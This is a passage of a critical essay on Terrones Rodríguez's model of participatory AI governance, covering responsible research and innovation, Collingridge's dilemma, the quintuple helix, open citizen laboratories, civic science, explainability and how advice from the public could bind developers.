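The description was already incomplete when the Salamanca journal received his manuscript, because OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, had created a for-profit subsidiary eight months earlier, in March 2019, to attract investors. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but must also take a stated public purpose into account. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about a quarter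 of the shares.

Transparency hasn't grown steadily either. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and details of its training data, citing competition and safety. More recently it has opened up in a different way, through outside assessments. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce, Goodfire, Apollo Research and METR, the last two of which had already tested some of its models before release. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

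Outside assessment is a real check on OpenAI, and it helps with anticipation, since outsiders may notice dangers that employees miss. But the assessors are specialists in testing and studying AI systems, so in Terrones's terms the arrangement widens the circle of experts. Members of the public don't take part, and the arrangement gives them no way to debate what OpenAI should build.

OpenAI came closer to participation in 2023, when it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI behaviour, but it said that, for now, the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions. Specialists also wrote Terrones's other example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so it has the same limitation, and neither example shows the whole model at work.

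### Collingridge's dilemma

Terrones cites David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* when he says that responsiveness allows people to change course. Collingridge is better known for explaining why this is difficult. Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

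The first half of the dilemma is a problem for anticipation. Urueña López lists it among four weaknesses of approaches that try to predict effects. Predictive methods also leave out what they can't model, such as changes in people's moral views, and they tend to focus on harm and neglect who will benefit. Finally, they look neutral when they aren't, since even taking an umbrella because rain is forecast assumes that one wants to stay dry.

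Inclusion also becomes harder, though Terrones doesn't discuss this. If nobody knows what a technology will do, the organisers of a deliberation can't be sure whom it will affect or whom to invite. An Amazon engineer working on the company's hiring tool in 2014 could have guessed that it would affect job applicants, but it is much harder to list the people a general-purpose AI model will affect.

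Terrones's best reply would be to stop treating anticipation as prediction. Practitioners of constructive technology assessment use scenarios to get people with different knowledge talking and to make them think more carefully about their choices, which can work even if none of the scenarios comes true. Terrones cites this tradition, but his own language of early warnings and a science of prediction fits poorly with it.

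Terrones could address the second half of the dilemma by borrowing from Collingridge, who advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct if they go wrong. A deliberating group could ask how easily a system could be withdrawn, which it can often answer without knowing the system's effects. For example, an employer can drop a scoring program in a day, but only if it has kept its human recruiters. Terrones's continuous loop would be useful here, as long as somebody had the power to order the withdrawal and make the developer pay for it.

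### Open debate, fixed aims

In *RRI y ambivalencia en el sistema de innovación de la UE* (2020), Rodríguez and Urueña raise a different problem, arguing that RRI is inherently ambivalent. It opens innovation to more people, but it also commits them in advance to a fixed set of norms, which limits what they can question. Anticipation is ambivalent too, because people can use images of the future either to challenge the direction of research or to find the easiest way to reach a goal that someone else has already chosen.

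Rodríguez, Urueña and Ibarra (2022) develop the argument further in *Inovação responsável antecipatória*. They say the main limit in the EU is a "techno-economic imperative", the assumption that research exists above all to produce growth and competitiveness. EU documents present these aims as compatible with every other goal. Horizon Europe, for instance, was supposed to serve the Sustainable Development Goals and strengthen European industry at the same time. If the goals never conflict, nobody has to discuss what to give up, and the public can debate how to innovate but has little room to question whether to do so.

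Terrones is open to this criticism because he also fixes some aims beforehand. He says responsible AI must serve human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, whatever the participants think of them. One of those goals calls for economic growth, so a group that wanted less growth to protect the environment would have part of its argument ruled out at the start.

Terrones has a good reply on human rights. Fair deliberation needs people who can speak freely and take part as equals, so a majority that voted away those rights would destroy the conditions that gave its vote authority. Fair debate therefore requires some limits. The reply doesn't cover all 17 development goals, which are a political agreement with a target date. Terrones would do better to treat them as a starting agenda that participants can criticise and rank. Rodríguez and Urueña allow for this answer because they think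 anticipation can still reveal alternatives if people use it to disrupt existing plans, though they admit that this strategy also has limits.

### When people still disagree

A deliberation may end without agreement even with open aims and good information. Urueña López notes that including more people raises questions about whose voice is legitimate, and that their values may have no common measure. More discussion won't necessarily settle a disagreement between people who already understand each other but want different things.

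Terrones Rodríguez discusses reducing conflict at length in his thesis. He follows the bioethicist Diego Gracia in warning against turning problems, which usually have several possible solutions, into dilemmas with only two. He adopts the planning theorist John Forester's hope that groups with unequal power can still find common ground. He also quotes the philosopher Luis Vega Reñón, who makes reasoned consensus an aim of public deliberation but adds that people don't always reach it.

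Neither the Salamanca article nor the thesis's section on deliberation has a rule for who decides in that case. In his account of civil society, Terrones adopts the political scientist Larry Diamond's view that civil society seeks to influence the state, not to govern in its place. This suggests that elected institutions should have the last word, but Terrones doesn't say so, and giving them the last word would be hard to reconcile with giving citizens a share in the control of technology.

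The model would work very differently depending on its decision rule. Suppose Amazon had brought recruiters, engineers and women's associations together, and the associations had rejected automated scoring while the recruiters wanted it. If Amazon decides, the other groups have only been consulted. If every group has a veto, any of them can stop the project. If the majority decides, the result depends on how many seats each group has, which somebody must settle before the discussion begins. Without a rule, the decision stays with whoever already controls the project, here Amazon.

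## Who would take part, and where

Terrones uses the helix models to identify who should help design AI, and proposes the open laboratory as the place where these participants would meet. In his later articles he says more about the environment's role in this and about public trust.

### From three helices to five

Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff developed the triple helix model of universities, companies and governments in the 1990s to explain innovation in economies that depend on knowledge. The three build joint networks and change internally as a result, and what they learn there leads to further changes.

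In 2009, Elias Carayannis and David Campbell added a fourth strand, made up of civil society, media and culture, and in 2010 they added a fifth, the natural environment. In a 2012 article with Thorsten Barth, they presented the quintuple helix as a way for a country to respond to global warming. They treat the five strands as subsystems of the country, with knowledge circulating among them.

Terrones Rodríguez took the first of the same two steps in *Revista CTS* and the second in the Salamanca article and the thesis. In *Revista CTS*, he defines the community as people who share a place, interests and characteristics, and connects it with civil society. He treats the environment there only as something AI should benefit. One of his examples is ARIES, a program that maps what an ecosystem provides and who depends on it.

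In his 2024 *Areté* article, Terrones Rodríguez names some critics of the triple helix. John Ziman feared that close ties with politics and the market would endanger the universal and communal character of science. Aant Elzinga suspected that research would end up serving political and industrial interests. Terrones concedes that such criticisms also apply to the quadruple helix, but he attributes them mostly to an undervaluing of interdisciplinary work. This dismisses the criticisms too quickly, because a patients' association can press researchers for a convenient result just as a company can. It would be better to let outsiders help choose a project's purpose but give them no vote on its test results.

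The term "community" also fits AI poorly. In *Areté*, Terrones follows the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who says a community needs bonds of affection and a shared culture. A village might qualify, but the people a credit-scoring program turns down have probably never met. Consumer groups or unions would have to represent them, so "civil society" is the more useful of Terrones's two terms.

### Who speaks for the environment

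Terrones combines Carayannis and Campbell's model with dialogic ethics, which depends on the agreement of those affected. An ecosystem can't accept or refuse anything, so people have to speak for it, and in *Areté* he doesn't say which people. Carayannis and Campbell don't have this difficulty, since information about a river, for example, can circulate without the river taking part.

His article in *SCIO*, published in December 2023, gives a moral reason for listening to them. He draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on each other rather than from the independent individual. Joan Tronto, one of its main theorists, includes the non-human world in this dependence. Terrones Rodríguez also uses Jonas's definition of responsibility as care, recognised as a duty, for a vulnerable being. He takes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh the idea that vulnerability arises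 in relationships, which technology now shapes, and is not simply a quantity to calculate and manage.

In practice this means looking at an AI system's whole life, including the mines, water and electricity it needs. Terrones outlines a procedure:

1. Ethicists and technical experts survey the environmental problems that arise over the system's life.
2. They work out which of these matter most morally.
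3. They identify the values that a particular product puts at risk.
4. Designers change the product accordingly.

Only specialists have a definite role in this article. Its argument doesn't use RRI or the helices, and the public deliberation of 2020 is largely absent.

The choice of spokespeople would affect the result. Suppose a company wants to power a data centre from a new hydroelectric dam. A climate scientist might welcome the low emissions, while a freshwater ecologist might oppose the dam because it could harm fish. Both would be speaking for the environment, so giving the environment a single seat would hide their disagreement.

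Ecuador, where Terrones used to teach, has a stronger way of representing nature. Its 2008 constitution gives nature rights that any person or community can ask the authorities to enforce, so nobody has to decide in advance who represents a forest. In 2021 its Constitutional Court used these rights to stop mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest. The people who spoke for Los Cedros could invoke enforceable rights, which a participant in a design workshop could not do.

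The environmental articles make an important addition to the 2020 proposal, a clearer willingness to do without some AI. Terrones agrees with the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, who introduced the term "sustainable AI", that gains in efficiency can't justify the environmental damage of certain uses. In *SCIO* he asks whether people should give up a device if it brings no considerable human benefit. If a deliberation can reach that conclusion, its participants can decide whether to use a device at all, as well as how to improve its design.

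His figures are less reliable. In *Areté* he repeats a 2017 forecast that processing data for AI could use 10% of all electricity by 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those not used for AI, used about 1.5% in 2024. The environmental case doesn't depend on that forecast, since a data centre can strain a local grid or water supply whatever the world total is.

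*Areté* still relies on RRI. Terrones takes shared responsibility and participation from it, and uses the quintuple helix to add sustainability. But he admits at the end that nobody has yet found a way to put the quintuple helix into practice for AI. He also admits that his model, which is meant to end the monopoly of AI experts, can't work without their commitment, and they are often reluctant to open up their work.

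### Civic science

Terrones bases the public's role on the idea of civic science, a term he traces in *Aurora* to Patrick Geddes, the Scottish biologist and town planner who wrote *Cities in Evolution* in 1915. Geddes thought that a city's institutions and buildings should grow from within, not be imposed from above. He wanted students of planning to walk through the city, listen to residents' problems and ask them for solutions. Terrones wants AI developers to treat the public in a similar way.

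The comparison has limits. Geddes's students could visit a street, find its residents and see what was wrong with the houses. The users of an AI system may live in fifty countries, and the fault may be invisible to each of them. A rejected job applicant can't tell from one letter that a program is rejecting women more often than men. Developers who only listened to complaints would miss this, so they would also need specialists to run statistical tests.

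The modern source is civic studies, a field that began to take shape at Tufts University in the United States in 2009. The political theorist Peter Levine says its question is "What should we do?", with the stress on "we". Terrones lists five of Levine's principles: people should learn from deliberation rather than just hold it, be humble about what they know, criticise practices from the inside, avoid hunting for root causes, and stay together as a community while they change course.

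Levine's most surprising advice is that it is often better to deal with part of a concrete problem than to attack a root cause and fail. This is hard to reconcile with Terrones's own writing, in which he blames scientism and technocracy and calls for a change in scientific culture. It does suit a laboratory, because twelve people with a free weekend can't end technocracy but might improve the appeals form for a benefits program.

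Terrones then says that what the European Commission calls "citizen science" follows civic science. The two overlap less than he implies. The Commission's examples include reporting birds, identifying galaxies, lending computer time and helping to fund projects. Volunteers can do all of these for research that scientists may have planned alone. In civic science as Terrones defines it, people who don't usually take part in science deliberate on its contested questions. Labelling photographs for an AI company would be participation in the Commission's broader sense, but it would give the volunteers no say over what the company did with the photographs.

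### Open laboratories

The open laboratory is meant to give civic science a physical place. Terrones quotes Marcos García, then director of Medialab-Prado, who said that such places let people go beyond ideas and build prototypes together. Terrones bases the laboratory for AI on RRI and constructive technology assessment, so people would discuss the technology while it is being designed.

He gives three examples of citizen laboratories and one of an AI laboratory:

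| Laboratory | Host | What happens there, according to Terrones | Citizens' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medialab-Prado, Madrid | City council | Open calls and working groups on culture, data, prototypes, democratic participation and citizen science | Anyone can join, alone or in a group |
| SantaLab, Santa Fe, Argentina | Provincial government | Public innovation and open government, on the quadruple-helix model | Self-organised groups bring initiatives |
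| LabIN, Granada | University of Granada | Ideas, prototypes and projects, largely online | A network of participating citizens |
| Norwegian Open AI Lab, Trondheim | Norwegian University of Science and Technology | AI research on health, energy, the ocean, the digital economy and smart environments | None mentioned |

The Norwegian case is the only one of Terrones's examples devoted to AI, but it is a poor example of what he wants because, unlike other laboratories he cites, it doesn't include citizens. According to the website description he quotes, the centre promotes partnerships between universities, companies, public bodies and research institutes. This is the triple helix, and "open" seems to mean open to partner organisations. Since 2020 the same university has also hosted NorwAI, a larger AI research centre of the same type, whose partners include the bank DNB and the telecommunications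 company Telenor.

Medialab-Prado's history is the most instructive of the four. Its participation laboratory, ParticipaLab, helped design a city observatory, and in 2019 the council drew the observatory's members by lot from Madrid's residents. The members could examine proposals that other residents had made online and send them to a public vote. This was very close to the link between deliberation and decision that Terrones's model lacks. But a new coalition took over the council that summer and soon replaced the randomly chosen members. In 2021 the council moved Medialab-Prado to Matadero, a municipal arts centre, and renamed it Medialab Matadero, despite a campaign by its supporters.

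SantaLab was also a government policy. Terrones quotes a web page from 2016 to 2019, and a different party took over the province in December 2019, before *Aurora* published his article. LabIN's university host is less exposed to elections. A laboratory would be in an even weaker position than either of these if it criticised AI systems bought by the authority that funded it. Its independence would need some protection, such as a budget fixed for several years. Terrones doesn't discuss how to finance or protect such a laboratory.

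He also leaves open how members would be chosen. A laboratory that admits anyone will tend to attract people with free time and an interest in technology. Drawing members by lot, as Madrid did for its observatory, would bring in a wider range of people, but few would know much about the system under discussion. An AI laboratory might need both, with residents chosen by lot judging a system's purpose and volunteers working on the prototype.

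### Explanation and trust

In his 2024 article in *Éndoxa*, Terrones Rodríguez moves from designing AI to explaining it. He gives three reasons for involving the public: people affected by AI deserve a voice, public money pays for much of the research, and participation can reveal errors and increase support.

Terrones writes about explainability, the principle that people should be able to understand what an AI system does and why. Computer scientists usually treat it as a technical problem. He worries that they produce explanations that satisfy other developers, and thinks they also need a theory of how science communicates with a democratic public.

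He rejects the "deficit model", the idea that the public distrusts science because it knows too little and that experts should therefore tell it more. In the interactive model of the philosopher José Antonio López Cerezo, people learn by taking part, and information passes both ways between experts and the public. For example, a hospital that uses a program to rank patients by urgency would hand out a leaflet explaining the ranking under the deficit model. It would also meet patients and nurses under the interactive model, and they might point out that people who speak poor Spanish describe their pain differently and are ranked too low.

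Terrones supports this with a 2015 experiment by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, who showed 40 Facebook users what the site's algorithm had removed from their news feeds. More than half had not known there was an algorithm. Terrones treats the study as evidence for bringing scientific questions into public deliberation, but the participants didn't deliberate with Facebook's engineers. When the researchers contacted them months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before, and they felt more in control, although Facebook still decided how the algorithm worked. Explaining a system can evidently make people feel better about it without giving them any power over it, which is a reason to be careful about using trust as the measure of success.

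The article still relies on RRI, which Terrones analyses with a scheme by Cecilie Glerup and Maja Horst. He finds two of the scheme's views of responsibility in RRI. In the first, science contributes to goals that society has set, and in the second, scientists and other people work out the goals together. Participants in a meeting would start with the Sustainable Development Goals under the first view, but might end up rejecting some of them under the second.

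Besides open laboratories, he mentions science cafés, science shops (which usually do research for community groups) and consensus conferences, in which a panel of lay people questions experts and writes a report. He gives an example from his own university, Ethos Living Lab, which Valencia's philosophy department started in 2018 to connect students and staff with professional associations. It was a teaching project to develop ethical and professional skills, so it provides little evidence about whether the wider public can influence AI.

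In *Desconfianza estética y conflictos ético-políticos ante el reto de la inteligencia artificial*, Jiménez González and Terrones Rodríguez (2024) start from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI and examine distrust through films released between 2019 and 2023. Terrones notes in *Éndoxa* that science fiction influences how people judge technology. A laboratory's organisers can therefore use films to anticipate fears that participants may bring, though whether those fears are justified depends on the systems themselves.

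### Responsible AI inside organisations

None of these articles tests the proposal on people who build AI. The nearest evidence from Spain is Tabarés's (2025) *Acerca de la idea de una Inteligencia Artificial Responsable*, a comparative case study of two companies that design and develop AI systems there. Tabarés concludes that responsible AI is still far from popular outside the digital platforms, and that developers do not adequately address the ethical and social implications of their systems.

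Tabarés studied only two companies, which can't represent a whole industry, and examined responsible AI as a general idea rather than Terrones's version of it. The result still casts doubt on a model that depends on experts' goodwill. If developers have hardly taken up the general idea, few are likely to seek out a citizen laboratory on their own initiative.

Another group of Spanish philosophers has tried to build responsibility into the organisations themselves. González-Esteban and Calvo (2022), in *Ethically governing artificial intelligence in the field of scientific research and innovation*, present the ETHNA System, a Horizon 2020 project for universities, research centres, technology parks and the bodies that fund research. Like Terrones, they draw on RRI and on the dialogic ethics of Habermas and the Valencia school. (Elsa González Esteban is also one of his sources on stakeholder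 theory.)

An RRI office or officer runs the system, works out what the organisation already does and draws up a plan. The system has three instruments: a code of ethics and good practice, an ethics committee for research and innovation, and an "ethics line" through which people inside or outside the organisation can ask questions and complain. Indicators track progress.

González-Esteban and Calvo give the example of "loneliness bracelets" for elderly people. Someone could use the ethics line to ask how the makers guarantee privacy and consent. The manager of the RRI office would check the question against the code and, if necessary, pass it to the committee for deliberation. The organisation would have to respond. In Terrones's laboratory, citizens have no comparable way to raise a concern with someone who has a duty to answer.

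The authors also write that codes don't make ethics part of an institution if they are drawn up without participation and not used in decisions, and neither do outside committees that offer complacent advice. But ETHNA could fail in the same way. Each organisation can choose which parts to adopt, so a university could take the code and the indicators and leave out the committee. Several of the ten arguments for joining concern reputation, funding and lower costs, which might attract organisations that want to look responsible with little effort. Each organisation also sets up the office that judges complaints against it.

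ETHNA is therefore closer to decisions than the open laboratory, but it gives outsiders less room to choose the subject. A citizen can ask how a bracelet protects privacy. It is harder to use a complaints line to argue that the money should go towards visitors for lonely people instead, a point that might come up early at an open laboratory.

### Advice without power

The main objection to open laboratories is that developers don't have to act on what they learn from them. A group might spend six months on a report about a welfare program, and the ministry could change nothing in response. Terrones would still see value in the exercise, because he wants laboratories to develop civic and democratic skills and build trust between experts and citizens.

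The part about skills is plausible, because people who have examined one algorithm may ask better questions about the next, and they can use what they have learned in elections, unions or court cases. But Terrones gives no measurements of this and doesn't compare participants with people who didn't take part.

The part about trust is weaker. Whether people have reason to trust a system's developers depends on whether they see their advice change the system. If they trust the developers even when their advice has no effect, the laboratory has mainly helped to win acceptance, which is what Rodríguez and Urueña accuse EU policy of seeking.

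Developers could avoid this without giving the laboratory a veto, by promising to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any they reject. A research funder that had adopted ETHNA could hold back part of a grant until the team had replied. City councils and provincial governments have a simpler option because they buy software. Madrid could have required a citizen laboratory's review before signing a contract for any AI system that affects residents, and published the review with the contract. The council would still have made the decision, but it would have had to explain publicly any choice to go against the advice.
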